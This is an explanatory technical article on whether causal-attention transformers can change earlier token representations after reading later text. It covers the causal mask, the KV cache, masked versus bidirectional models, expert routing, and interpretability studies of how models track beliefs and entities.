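# Whether causal-attention transformers can revise earlier token representations after later context

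## How a causal transformer builds and stores token representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next word. Picking a word, appending it and running the network again, over and over, produces longer text. The models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original design had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most current language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". They are also causal, which means that what the network computes for a word depends only on that word and the words before it.

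Human readers can reinterpret an earlier word after reading later ones. Someone who reads "The bank was" may picture a building with tellers, then switch to the side of a river on reaching "steep". If the sentence ends in "closed" instead, the first guess can stand. Whether a causal transformer can also revise "bank" after reading "steep" depends on what the network stores at each word and on what counts as revision.

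### From words to columns of vectors

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Suppose "The bank was steep" is split into four tokens, one per word. The network looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. At this stage, "bank" gets the same row whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The network must also represent word order. The original 2017 transformer adds a position vector to each token's row, while many later designs incorporate position during the attention step.

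Each token position has its own column. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the column as a stream. The token's embedding enters at the bottom, and each layer adds something to it on the way up. The vector after a given layer is the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer. These vectors have the same length at every layer of a model. They had 512 numbers in the original transformer, which had six decoder layers, and they have 16,384 in the largest Llama 3.1, which has 126 layers. In that Llama model, the four tokens of "The bank was steep" produce 504 layer outputs, so "the representation of *bank*" is incomplete without a specified layer.

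In each layer, attention gathers information from other columns, and a feedforward network then transforms each column separately, using the same weights at every position. A normalisation step before each of these rescales the vector, also within a single column. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions, so "steep" can affect the representation at "bank" only through attention.

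After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. During training it makes this prediction at every position, so Jurafsky and Martin describe the early layers as representing the current token and the highest layers as usually representing the next one. The final vector at "bank" is therefore largely a prediction of what follows "The bank", and a middle layer may be a better place to look for the meaning of "bank" itself.

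### Attention and the causal mask

At each layer the network multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query and keys determine how much one position draws on another, and the values are what it draws. To update the column for "was", the network takes the dot product of the query at "was" with the keys at "The", "bank" and "was" itself, where a larger product means a closer match. It divides each product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, to keep the numbers in a workable range. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network uses these weights to sum the value vectors, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the column. Each layer runs many copies of this procedure in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer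 has eight heads per layer, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 128.

For all positions at once, the calculation inside one head is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and QKᵀ is the grid of scores for every pair of positions. M is the causal mask. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 when position j is the same as position i or earlier, and −∞ when j is later. For the four-word sentence it looks like this, with the position under update on the left and the position it might draw on along the top:

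| | The | bank | was | steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **bank** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **was** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **steep** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a later position gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the scores for "bank" against the four words are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without the mask, the weights would be about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, with nearly two thirds of the weight on "steep". With the mask, they are about 0.27, 0.73, 0 and 0. The mask has to come before the softmax. Setting the last two weights to zero afterwards would leave the first two at about 0.03 and 0.09. Those values depend on the score for "steep" through the shared sum, so some information about the later word would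 reach the earlier column.

The mask is needed because the network trains on whole passages at once, with every position predicting the next token. If the column for "bank" could draw on "was", the next token, it could copy the answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model architecture, notes that this shortcut would disappear in use, because the next token does not exist yet at generation time. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to "prevent leftward information flow" for the same reason. Within the maximum text length the model accepts, the mask does not limit how far back a position can draw.

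### Reading a prompt, generating text, and the KV cache

When a user submits "The bank was steep" as a prompt, all four tokens are available from the start, and the network computes their columns in parallel, one layer after another. The causal mask still applies, as it does in training, so each column draws only on its own token and the ones before it, and "steep" cannot affect the representation of "bank".

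A transformer generates text one token at a time. If the prompt was "The bank was" and the model has just produced "steep", the network now has to build a fourth column. Each layer needs one new query for this, along with the keys and values of all the earlier positions. The network could recompute those keys and values from the text, but instead it stores them in the KV cache and appends the new position's key and value. Jurafsky and Martin present the cache purely as a way to avoid redundant computation. For every past position, it holds a key and a value for the heads at each layer. Later tokens depend on the past only through these keys and values, so the old queries and column vectors can be discarded. Reading and generating therefore differ in when columns are computed, but the dependencies between positions are the same in both.

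The cache works only because of the mask. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Esoteric Language Models* that if positions could draw on later ones, each new token would change the keys and values everywhere, and the stored copies would be out of date at every step. They work on diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, usually without a causal mask. Their version, which uses causal attention and an exact cache, generated text about 14 times faster than a standard diffusion model at a length of 2,048 tokens, and about 65 times faster at 8,192. Some of the gain comes from skipping blanks that are not yet due to be filled, so the cache does not account for all of it. Even so, engineers have a strong practical reason, separate from how language works, to leave earlier token representations unchanged.

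### Models without the mask

The best-known transformer without a causal mask is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) explain that in "I accessed the bank account", a left-to-right model represents "bank" based on "I accessed the", whereas BERT also uses "account". This is called bidirectional attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Speech and Language Processing* that the only change to the transformer block is removing the mask from the attention formula.

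Training has to change much more, because a network that can already see the next word learns nothing from predicting it. BERT's training procedure instead picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and scores the network on recovering the originals. (The "masked" in "masked language model" refers to these hidden tokens, not to the causal mask.) The trained network gives good representations of finished text, but people generally do not use it to write text.

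In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) measured how far a word's vector moves in BERT as more text comes in. They ran the model on a sentence's first word, then on its first two words, and so on, starting from scratch each time. After each addition, they compared the word's last-layer vector with its previous one using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Across three sets of sentences, the next word shifted the vector by 0.34 to 0.39 on average, and the word after that shifted it by 0.09 to 0.12. These were control sentences without the misleading openings studied elsewhere in the paper, so there was no wrong reading to repair. Ordinary context accounts for most of the movement, so a large shift alone is poor evidence that a word has switched from one meaning to another.

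### Three things people mean by "revising"

In a causal model, the column for "bank" can draw only on "The bank", whether the sentence goes on to "steep" or "closed". The column need not hold one settled meaning. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a sentence that breaks off at "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the next words could be "was too tired" or "was too wide". They suggest that the vector at "it" might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. The vector at "bank" may likewise carry something of both senses, perhaps with the financial one dominant. It contains no information about which ending follows. That information is available at the last word, whose column can draw on both "bank" and "steep".

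With this in view, one can pull apart three claims that often go under the same verb.

*In-place revision* changes a representation already computed at an earlier position. In the example, it would change the vector at "bank", or its cached key and value, after the model reads "steep". BERT does this whenever it is rerun on a longer text.

*Re-encoding* means computing a new representation of the same content at a later position, where more context is visible. At "steep", an attention head can bring over the value from "bank", and the layers above can combine the two into a representation that means roughly "riverbank". The network then has two representations of the bank, an older one at the second position and an updated one at the fourth. Any later token can still attend to the older one.

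A *changed answer* is a difference in the model's output. Suppose a user asks whether one could open an account at the bank, once after "There is a bank" and once after "There is a bank, and it is steep", and the reply changes from yes to no. Something in the computation responded to the extra words, but we can't tell from the reply what it was. The model may have re-encoded the bank, or it could equally have relied on "steep" alone, since places that offer accounts are seldom described as steep. The changed answer is therefore not evidence that the vector at "bank" changed.

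Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing changes to earlier representations with corrections made in later tokens. Madureira and colleagues describe the token representations of causal models as static and count the inability to revise as a disadvantage. They give the example of a part-of-speech labeler that must label "can" as a verb or a noun as soon as it reaches the word, and cannot change the label afterward. A chatbot can still correct itself halfway through a reply because it makes the correction in later tokens, while the earlier labels and vectors stay the same.

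The difference matters to researchers who train probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as truth from a representation, because a probe at "bank" uses a different record of the sentence from a probe at "steep". It also raises the question of which of the three can happen in a causal transformer, and how. The mask seems to prevent in-place revision during an ordinary run, though an indirect path through several layers still has to be ruled out. Re-encoding and changed answers are possible without modifying the model, but it is uncertain how reliably they occur and where in the network. Interventions can also leave the trained weights unchanged, such as giving the model the sentence twice so that the second "bank" comes after the first "steep", editing the stored keys and values directly, or removing the mask from a model that has never run without it.

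## Why later tokens cannot change earlier representations

The causal mask stops "bank" from drawing directly on "steep". A short proof shows that information also cannot reach "bank" indirectly, by moving from "steep" into another column at one layer and from there into "bank" at the next. The proof also shows which design choices would let later text affect earlier representations, and some real models use them.

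### The proof, one layer at a time

Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, with l = 0 for the embedding. Leaving out normalisation, a standard decoder layer does two things, which *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) sets out in roughly this form:

a(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = a(i, l) + FFN(a(i, l))

FFN is the feedforward network. At every layer, h(i, l) depends only on tokens 1 to i. We prove this by induction, showing that it holds at the bottom layer and that if it holds at one layer, it holds at the next.

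Induction on the layers shows that h(i, l), the representation at position i after layer l, depends only on tokens 1 to i. This holds at layer 0 because h(i, 0) is computed from token i and its position. If it holds at every position after layer l−1, then attention at position i in layer l uses only positions j ≤ i, whose representations depend only on tokens 1 to j, so its output depends only on tokens 1 to i. The feedforward network and normalisation steps act on each position separately, so the claim also holds after layer l. Keys and values are computed from the same representations, so the result applies to the KV cache as well.

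Information from "steep" can't reach "bank" indirectly through other positions, because any route would have to pass from a later position to an earlier one at some point, and no layer allows this. The column for "was" can't relay the information because it can't attend to "steep" either.

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove as a lemma that if two inputs agree on their first i rows, a single attention layer gives the same output at row i for both, whatever its weights. Adding layers therefore doesn't let later tokens change earlier representations. Neither does looping, where a model runs the same layers several times to get more computation from the same parameters, because each pass is equivalent to adding layers with repeated weights.

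A small numerical example shows the effect of the mask. Suppose two positions have values 1 and 5, and the scores from position 1 are 0 for itself and ln 3 for position 2. The exponentials of these scores are 1 and 3. Without the mask, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so position 1 outputs 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. With the mask, the second exponential becomes zero, so the weights are 1 and 0 and position 1 outputs 1. If the second value changes from 5 to 9, the unmasked output rises to 7, but the masked output is still 1.

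Adding layers does not let position 2 affect position 1. In a simplified example that omits the step of adding the old vector back in, each layer's outputs become the next layer's values, and position 2 splits its weight evenly between the two positions. With the mask, position 2 goes from 5 to 3, then 2, then 1.5 as it mixes in position 1's value at each layer, while position 1 stays at 1.

### A task the mask makes impossible

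Alur and colleagues use the lemma to show that a masked model cannot do one simple task in place. In this task, called inverse permutation learning, the model receives a shuffled list and an exact description of the shuffle, and must restore the original order. They chose it because a model that could put its inputs into a standard order would give the same answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of how the user ordered the options.

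The paper's model is a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer, no feedforward networks, and a simple marker for each position. Each layer stores its output next to its input instead of adding the two. This makes the algebra easier and, by an earlier result cited in the paper, does not change what the model can express. For a list of d items, the input has d rows describing the shuffle, followed by d rows holding the shuffled items. The model succeeds if the restored list appears, in order, in some block of its internal vectors.

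Suppose the list is A, B, C and the shuffle turns it into B, C, A. Rows 1 to 3 describe the shuffle, and rows 4 to 6 hold B, C and A. The restored list needs three rows and starts with A, so A must appear in row 4 or earlier. But A enters at row 6, and row 4 cannot depend on row 6, so row 4 is the same for every possible A and wrong for some of them. Any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item to a later place, and restoring the list means moving that item back. Alur and colleagues conclude that for every such shuffle, a model of any depth, with any weights, fails to restore at least one list.

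Leaving out feedforward networks doesn't weaken this conclusion, since they process each position separately and can't carry A to an earlier row. The requirement that the restored list fit into the rows of the input, in a single pass, matters much more. The theorem doesn't rule out a chatbot writing out the restored list after the prompt, because each token it writes adds a new row at the end.

Alur and colleagues give two constructions that make the task feasible, each with two layers. One removes the mask. Its first layer copies the description of the shuffle alongside the shuffled items, and its second layer uses that description to fetch each item into its proper place in the upper rows, revising them in place. The other keeps the mask and adds d blank "scratch" tokens to the end of the input. Its first layer does the same copying, and its second layer fetches the items into the scratch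 rows. In the example, rows 7 to 9 end up holding A, B, C, but rows 4 to 6 still hold the shuffled list, so the model has re-encoded the list instead of revising it in place.

They also trained two-layer models on lists of ten items, with and without the mask, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed. The masked model finished with a mean squared error of about 2.5, no better than random guessing, and the unmasked model with about 0.00015. They report no such training run for the scratch-token construction, which shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. They conjecture that the construction helps explain why models do better when they write intermediate text before answering.

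### Checking a real model

Anyone with access to a model's internals can test the rule by running the model on "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" and comparing the vectors at "bank" at every layer. In exact arithmetic, the vectors are identical. They sometimes differ on real hardware, but most of the reasons are unrelated to revision.

The first check is whether the tokens match, because tokenisation depends on what comes next and adding text can change the last token of the old prefix. *TokTier* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1, whose tokeniser produces one token for " pipeline" but two, " pipe" and "line", when it processes the halves separately. Comparing a prompt ending in " pipe" with the same prompt continued by "line" therefore means comparing two different tokens, and every later position has shifted by one.

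The same problem affects text generation, where *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls it the "prompt boundary problem". A common remedy, token healing, backs up one token before continuing. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) points out that backing up one token is not always enough. For the prefix test, it is easier to compare the token IDs and use only positions before the first mismatch.

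Positions can also shift while the tokens stay the same. Software that processes several texts in a batch often adds padding tokens on the left to make them equally long. A text with a short continuation then gets more padding than one with a long continuation, which moves "bank" further to the right. Depending on how the model represents position, this shift can change the vector for "bank". Using continuations with the same number of tokens avoids this.

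Rounding is harder to get rid of. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because −100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to −100,000,000. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests into batches, and that GPU routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different vectors depending on which other requests the server is handling.

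*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these differences in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, changing only the batch size moved the vector at the last prompt token by a median of about 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. Float16, which keeps three more bits of precision, reduced this to between 0.1% and 0.2%. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the vectors in two of the models were identical to the last bit, and the third model's differed by less than one part in a million.

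A 1.3% shift from this noise corresponds to a cosine distance of less than 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the average shift the next word caused in BERT, which has no causal mask. The noise also has no consistent direction. Khatri found that each batch size behaved like a new random draw of rounding error, and that only 0.076% of probe verdicts at the prompt changed. Rounding error would not explain a difference at "bank" that is much larger than this or that depends on what the continuation means.

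The KV cache introduces rounding differences of its own. Reusing stored keys and values is mathematically the same as recomputing them, but it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the order of the sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared the two methods using one request at a time. When the server recomputed everything, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. When it reused the stored prefix, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a different output from the recomputed run in 37.4% of multi-turn tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. Because one changed token can change all the text after it, these percentages are weak evidence of how far any single vector moved.

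A careful version of the test therefore recomputes both texts from scratch, one at a time, with continuations of equal length, and repeats the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that 32-bit arithmetic shrank the gap between cached and uncached runs by at least eight orders of magnitude. A real dependence on later text would not shrink like that. The test could also use GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this approach for one serving system.

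It also helps to supply the text instead of letting the model generate it. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the texts to diverge by the twentieth generated token. Probe classifications changed on 12.9% of the examples where the tokens had diverged, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched. Nearly all of the apparent instability came from running the probes on different text.

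Some models fail the test by design because they let all the prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions and apply the causal mask only to the text they generate. If "steep" is part of the prompt in such a model, it changes the vector at "bank", and the difference remains under all of these controls. If the model generates "steep" after the prompt, the vector at "bank" does not change.

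### When expert routing lets later tokens in

The proof assumes that everything outside attention happens within a single column, which isn't true of some mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feedforward network in some or all layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. Each token uses only a few experts, which saves computation.

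In token-choice routing, the usual scheme, the router scores the experts for each token using only that token's vector and picks the few with the highest scores. This preserves causality, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out, and the proof applies unchanged. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead picks the tokens with the highest scores from the whole group, which spreads the work evenly between experts.

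Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and scores "The" at 0.7, "bank" at 0.6 and "was" at 0.3. If the last word is "closed", with a score of 0.1, the expert processes "The" and "bank". If the last word is "steep", with a score of 0.9, the expert processes "steep" and "The" instead. The later word therefore changes the vector for "bank", even though attention is causally masked.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much information can leak this way. If each token uses K experts on average, and R is K divided by the total number of experts, the assignments in one layer can carry more than K log₂((1−R)/R) bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, R is 1/8 and the formula gives about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers give just over 50 bits, and identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000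 takes only about 15, so in principle the routing could leak the exact next token to each position.

That is a limit on capacity, and a trained model might use little of it. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with expert-choice routing and varied how many tokens the experts chose from at a time. When they cut the group from 8,192 tokens to 512, which should make the leak easier to exploit, the training loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%. The drop largely went away when they shuffled tokens between groups, so that a token's neighbours were no longer competing with it. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use the leak. (Their own method balances the load using counts from earlier batches, which avoids the problem.)

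A model that relies on this leak in training loses it when generating text. Designers have found several ways to avoid this problem. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses a similar selection to decide which tokens a layer processes, tested two. One trains the router so that a token's score alone indicates whether it would be selected, and the other adds a small network to predict the selection. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) compares each token's score with a running cutoff. With any of these methods, each token's routing during generation depends on that token alone, so later tokens again cannot change earlier representations.

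*Expert Threshold Routing* also describes earlier methods in which experts choose among tokens from different texts in a batch. In these methods, later tokens in a text don't affect earlier ones, but the vectors for one user's prompt can depend on another user's prompt, which raises privacy concerns.

*Lory* (2024) is a less clear case. During training, it routes each segment of text using the previous segment, so later tokens don't affect earlier ones. At inference, each layer makes one routing decision from the average of the vectors across the whole prompt. If the model then uses the resulting network to process the prompt tokens, the last token can affect the vector at the first. Whether the proof applies to a mixture-of-experts model therefore depends on how its router works.

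### Anticipating later text is different from responding to it

Training can seem like an exception to the rule, because later words affect how the model learns to represent earlier ones. When a model in training processes "The bank was steep", its error in predicting "steep" depends partly on the keys and values at "bank", and the training procedure adjusts the weights that produced them. In a passage of 64 tokens, what the model computes at the first position can affect its predictions at all the others.

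Training adjusts the weights across a huge number of texts, but they stay fixed when the trained model runs. A model that has read "The bank was" uses the same weights whether the next word turns out to be "steep" or "closed", so it computes the same vector at "bank". That vector can reflect which continuations are likely. A probe on it might predict "closed" fairly well, but only because "closed" often follows "The bank was".

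*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests how much of this anticipation occurs. It compares two explanations for why earlier vectors help with later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at position i that is of no use for the prediction there but will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps most with the current prediction happens to help with later ones too.

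To separate these, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier vectors. A myopic model can still use earlier vectors, but training doesn't reward preparing them for later use. If it does much worse than a normally trained model, pre-caching must have been important to the normal model's performance.

They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer model struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later. Normally trained models did this. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer, although the output there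 doesn't need it. After adjusting for how often the switch was on, the normally trained models' errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, while the myopic models' ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on passages of 64 tokens. The normal version reached a loss of 3.28 (lower is better), the myopic version 3.40, and a version that could not use earlier tokens 5.33. The myopic version therefore kept most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare information for later tokens, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation better for a model of that size.

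The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching. This evidence is weaker because these runs started from models that had already had normal training, so some of the gap could come from forcing a model to drop behavior it had already learned. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range preparation, so we can infer little from these results about how much pre-caching today's far larger models do with long documents.

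Any preparation a model does for later tokens doesn't depend on what those tokens turn out to be. In one version of the artificial task, the switch was on only 1% of the time. The model still computed each sine, even though about nine times in ten none of the next ten positions needed it.

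## How later positions combine and update earlier information

A model can answer correctly after an update by re-encoding earlier information at a later position, even though the original vectors stay fixed. Researchers have traced this process in some fairly large models, mostly on short artificial stories.

### Looking up a stored fact

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob grabs a bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs a cup and fills it with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one person believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that person neither filled the container nor saw the other person fill it. Their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, got 95% of these questions right. They found the same lookback mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct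 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

They call the mechanism a lookback. It relies on ordering IDs, which are patterns inside a token's vector that record whether the token is the first or second character, object or drink in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer each have a "first" ID, and Carla, the cup and coffee each have a "second" one. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

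1. During the story, the column at "coffee" picks up the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup. These form an *address*. The same column also holds coffee's own ordering ID, "second drink", which is the *payload*, the information a later position will need.
2. During the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up the same two IDs from their earlier mentions and pass them to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". This copy is the *pointer*.
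3. At the colon, an attention head turns the pointer into a query. The query matches the key that the address produces at "coffee", so the head brings back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches coffee's own ordering ID, and this time the payload is the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the vector from the same place in another run. In the other run's story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer is "tea" and the vector at the colon should hold the pointer "first drink". Pasting that pointer into the original run should produce "beer", which is not the answer in either run. Llama-3-70B consistently answered "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52. When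 they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs, as expected if the vector holds the word itself by then. The "beer" result is strong evidence for the pointer, because a vector that held only the word "tea" could not have produced it.

The answer also depends on the vectors stored at the drink tokens during the story. Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two story sentences, which gave the same word "beer" the ordering IDs of the second sentence. Patching in the vectors at both drinks from this reversed story, in layers 33 to 38, made the model name the other drink. Patching the names and containers in layers 20 to 34 also changed the answer, but only if the vectors at the drinks were held fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

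Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because the question comes after the story, so labeling each fact for later positions to retrieve is easier than working out answers to every possible question in advance. This looks like the pre-caching described earlier, although patching shows only that the model uses the labels, not why training produced them.

### When a later sentence changes the answer

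Another version of the story adds two sentences at the end, saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe Bob's. This changes the correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee". The added sentences can't change the vectors of the story tokens before them, yet Llama-3-70B got 92% of questions of this kind right, so the update must happen at later positions.

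Prakash and colleagues propose that the sentence about who can see whom produces one more identifier, a visibility ID. One copy stays in that sentence as an address, and another travels to the question as a pointer. To test this, they took vectors from a run in which Bob could see Carla and patched them into a run in which he could not:

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink |
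|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Patching either set alone between layers 24 and 31 had no effect. This fits a lookback in those layers, since replacing only one set would leave the address and pointer mismatched.

It is less clear what information this lookback retrieves. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the results suggested that it retrieves the ordering ID of the person being watched, which would let the model find Carla's drink when answering a question about Bob. They call this speculation, because stories with only two characters can't settle it.

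The ability is also limited. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 31% of the visibility questions correctly, and none of the three main models could answer them consistently when the stories had three characters. A smaller set of patching experiments on BigToM, an existing dataset of more natural stories, gave similar results, but the model stored the ordering information in different directions of its vectors.

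### Adding and removing objects

Nobody refills a container in these stories, so they don't show what happens when the same thing changes several times. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with a task about seven boxes. The prompt lists what is in each box, then gives operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name everything now in that box.

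One way to do this is to keep a running list of what each box contains and update it after each operation. The final vector would then hold the whole list, whichever box the question is about. The other way is to leave the operations where they are and collect the relevant ones once the queried box appears in the prompt.

To tell these apart, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the final "the". For each of 100 objects, a "global" probe predicted which box it was in, if any, and a "local" probe predicted only whether it was in the box the prompt asked about. On objects that the prompt mentioned, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%), while the local probes were nearly 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Probing at the full stop after the last operation worked no better, and the phrases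 describing the operations didn't contain a readable update of the boxes they affected.

Tang and colleagues found that the box's earlier and final contents were readable around the same layers. This suggests that the last position combines the operations in parallel. If it applied them one at a time in successive layers, the earlier contents should be readable in lower layers than the final contents.

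A linear probe on one vector can't rule out a running list spread over many positions, or one stored in a form the probe can't read. The models also weren't very good at the task in this setting, and a model that solved it reliably might do it differently. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B named exactly the right objects in only 26% to 56% of cases, depending on how many operations affected the box.

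The model seems to handle "Put" operations much like the original description of the boxes. Tang and colleagues found that it binds the new object to its box and later finds the object by its place in the order. It mostly uses different attention heads for this binding but passes the positions along in the same directions of the vector.

"Remove" is harder, because the model can't erase the earlier "the jar is in Box 2". Instead, the second "jar", in "Remove the jar from Box 2", carries what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. Adding a remove operation to the prompt raised the scores of most of the objects mentioned, but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. When the researchers erased the tag at the second "jar" in the early layers, the model started listing the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag the model uses therefore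 marks the jar as removed without specifying which box it left.

In the original task this shortcut does no harm, because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of prompt in which it should fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
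| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the peach example, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to get the order of operations right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on this example, so the larger model must have a way to let a later "put" override an earlier "remove".

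The two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles seem to disagree about whether language models track anything. Prakash and colleagues found small separate records, such as the one at "coffee" that links the drink to Carla and her cup. Tang and colleagues looked for one up-to-date account of all the boxes and didn't find it. A model can have the separate records without the overall account if it retrieves the records it needs only after a question appears. In both papers, the columns that reflect an update come after the original fact. But the papers differ in models and tasks, and Prakash and colleagues did not test for a running account, so it is too early to say that language models never keep one.

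### Old vectors still drive the answer

Because earlier token representations stay unchanged, they can keep influencing answers long after the model has processed them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) showed this in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, depends on Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

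They looked for "Texas" with their Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a vector into the words it most strongly promotes. The lens estimates how a small change to the vector would affect the model's output, averaged over many texts. From layer 6, it ranked "Texas" among the top five words at "Dallas", so the model had worked out the state and stored it in the city's column.

Zahedi and colleagues then edited that column. They removed the part of the vector that pointed along the lens's direction for "Texas" and added a part four times as large along its direction for "California". After this edit at layer 21, the model answered "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US cities, the same swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. For cities elsewhere in the world, swapping the country at layer 18 worked in 98% of pairs. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city instead of the state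 worked in only 65% of the US pairs, so later positions seem to rely more on the stored state than on the city's name.

An edit to the city's column changes the answer only if it comes before later positions have read from that column. Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole vector at the city token from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas run. This changed the answer at layers up to 24 but had no effect from layer 25 onward. Copying the vector at the last token had an effect only from layer 25. By then the last position already has the information used for this answer, though the city's column could still affect the next generated token through the KV cache.

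"Texas" was also readable at the last token from layer 23. But replacing it there with another state produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of US pairs, and in the Dallas example the model output "California". Information that is readable at a position may therefore have little effect on what the model does next.

This is good evidence that stored states drive answers when nothing in the prompt contradicts them. It doesn't show how much those states would still affect the answer after a later correction, because none of these prompts contained one. Zahedi and colleagues also tested only one model, on the 25 of 46 US prompts it already answered correctly. In the hat and pill examples, by contrast, a newer tag overrode an old record that was still correct.

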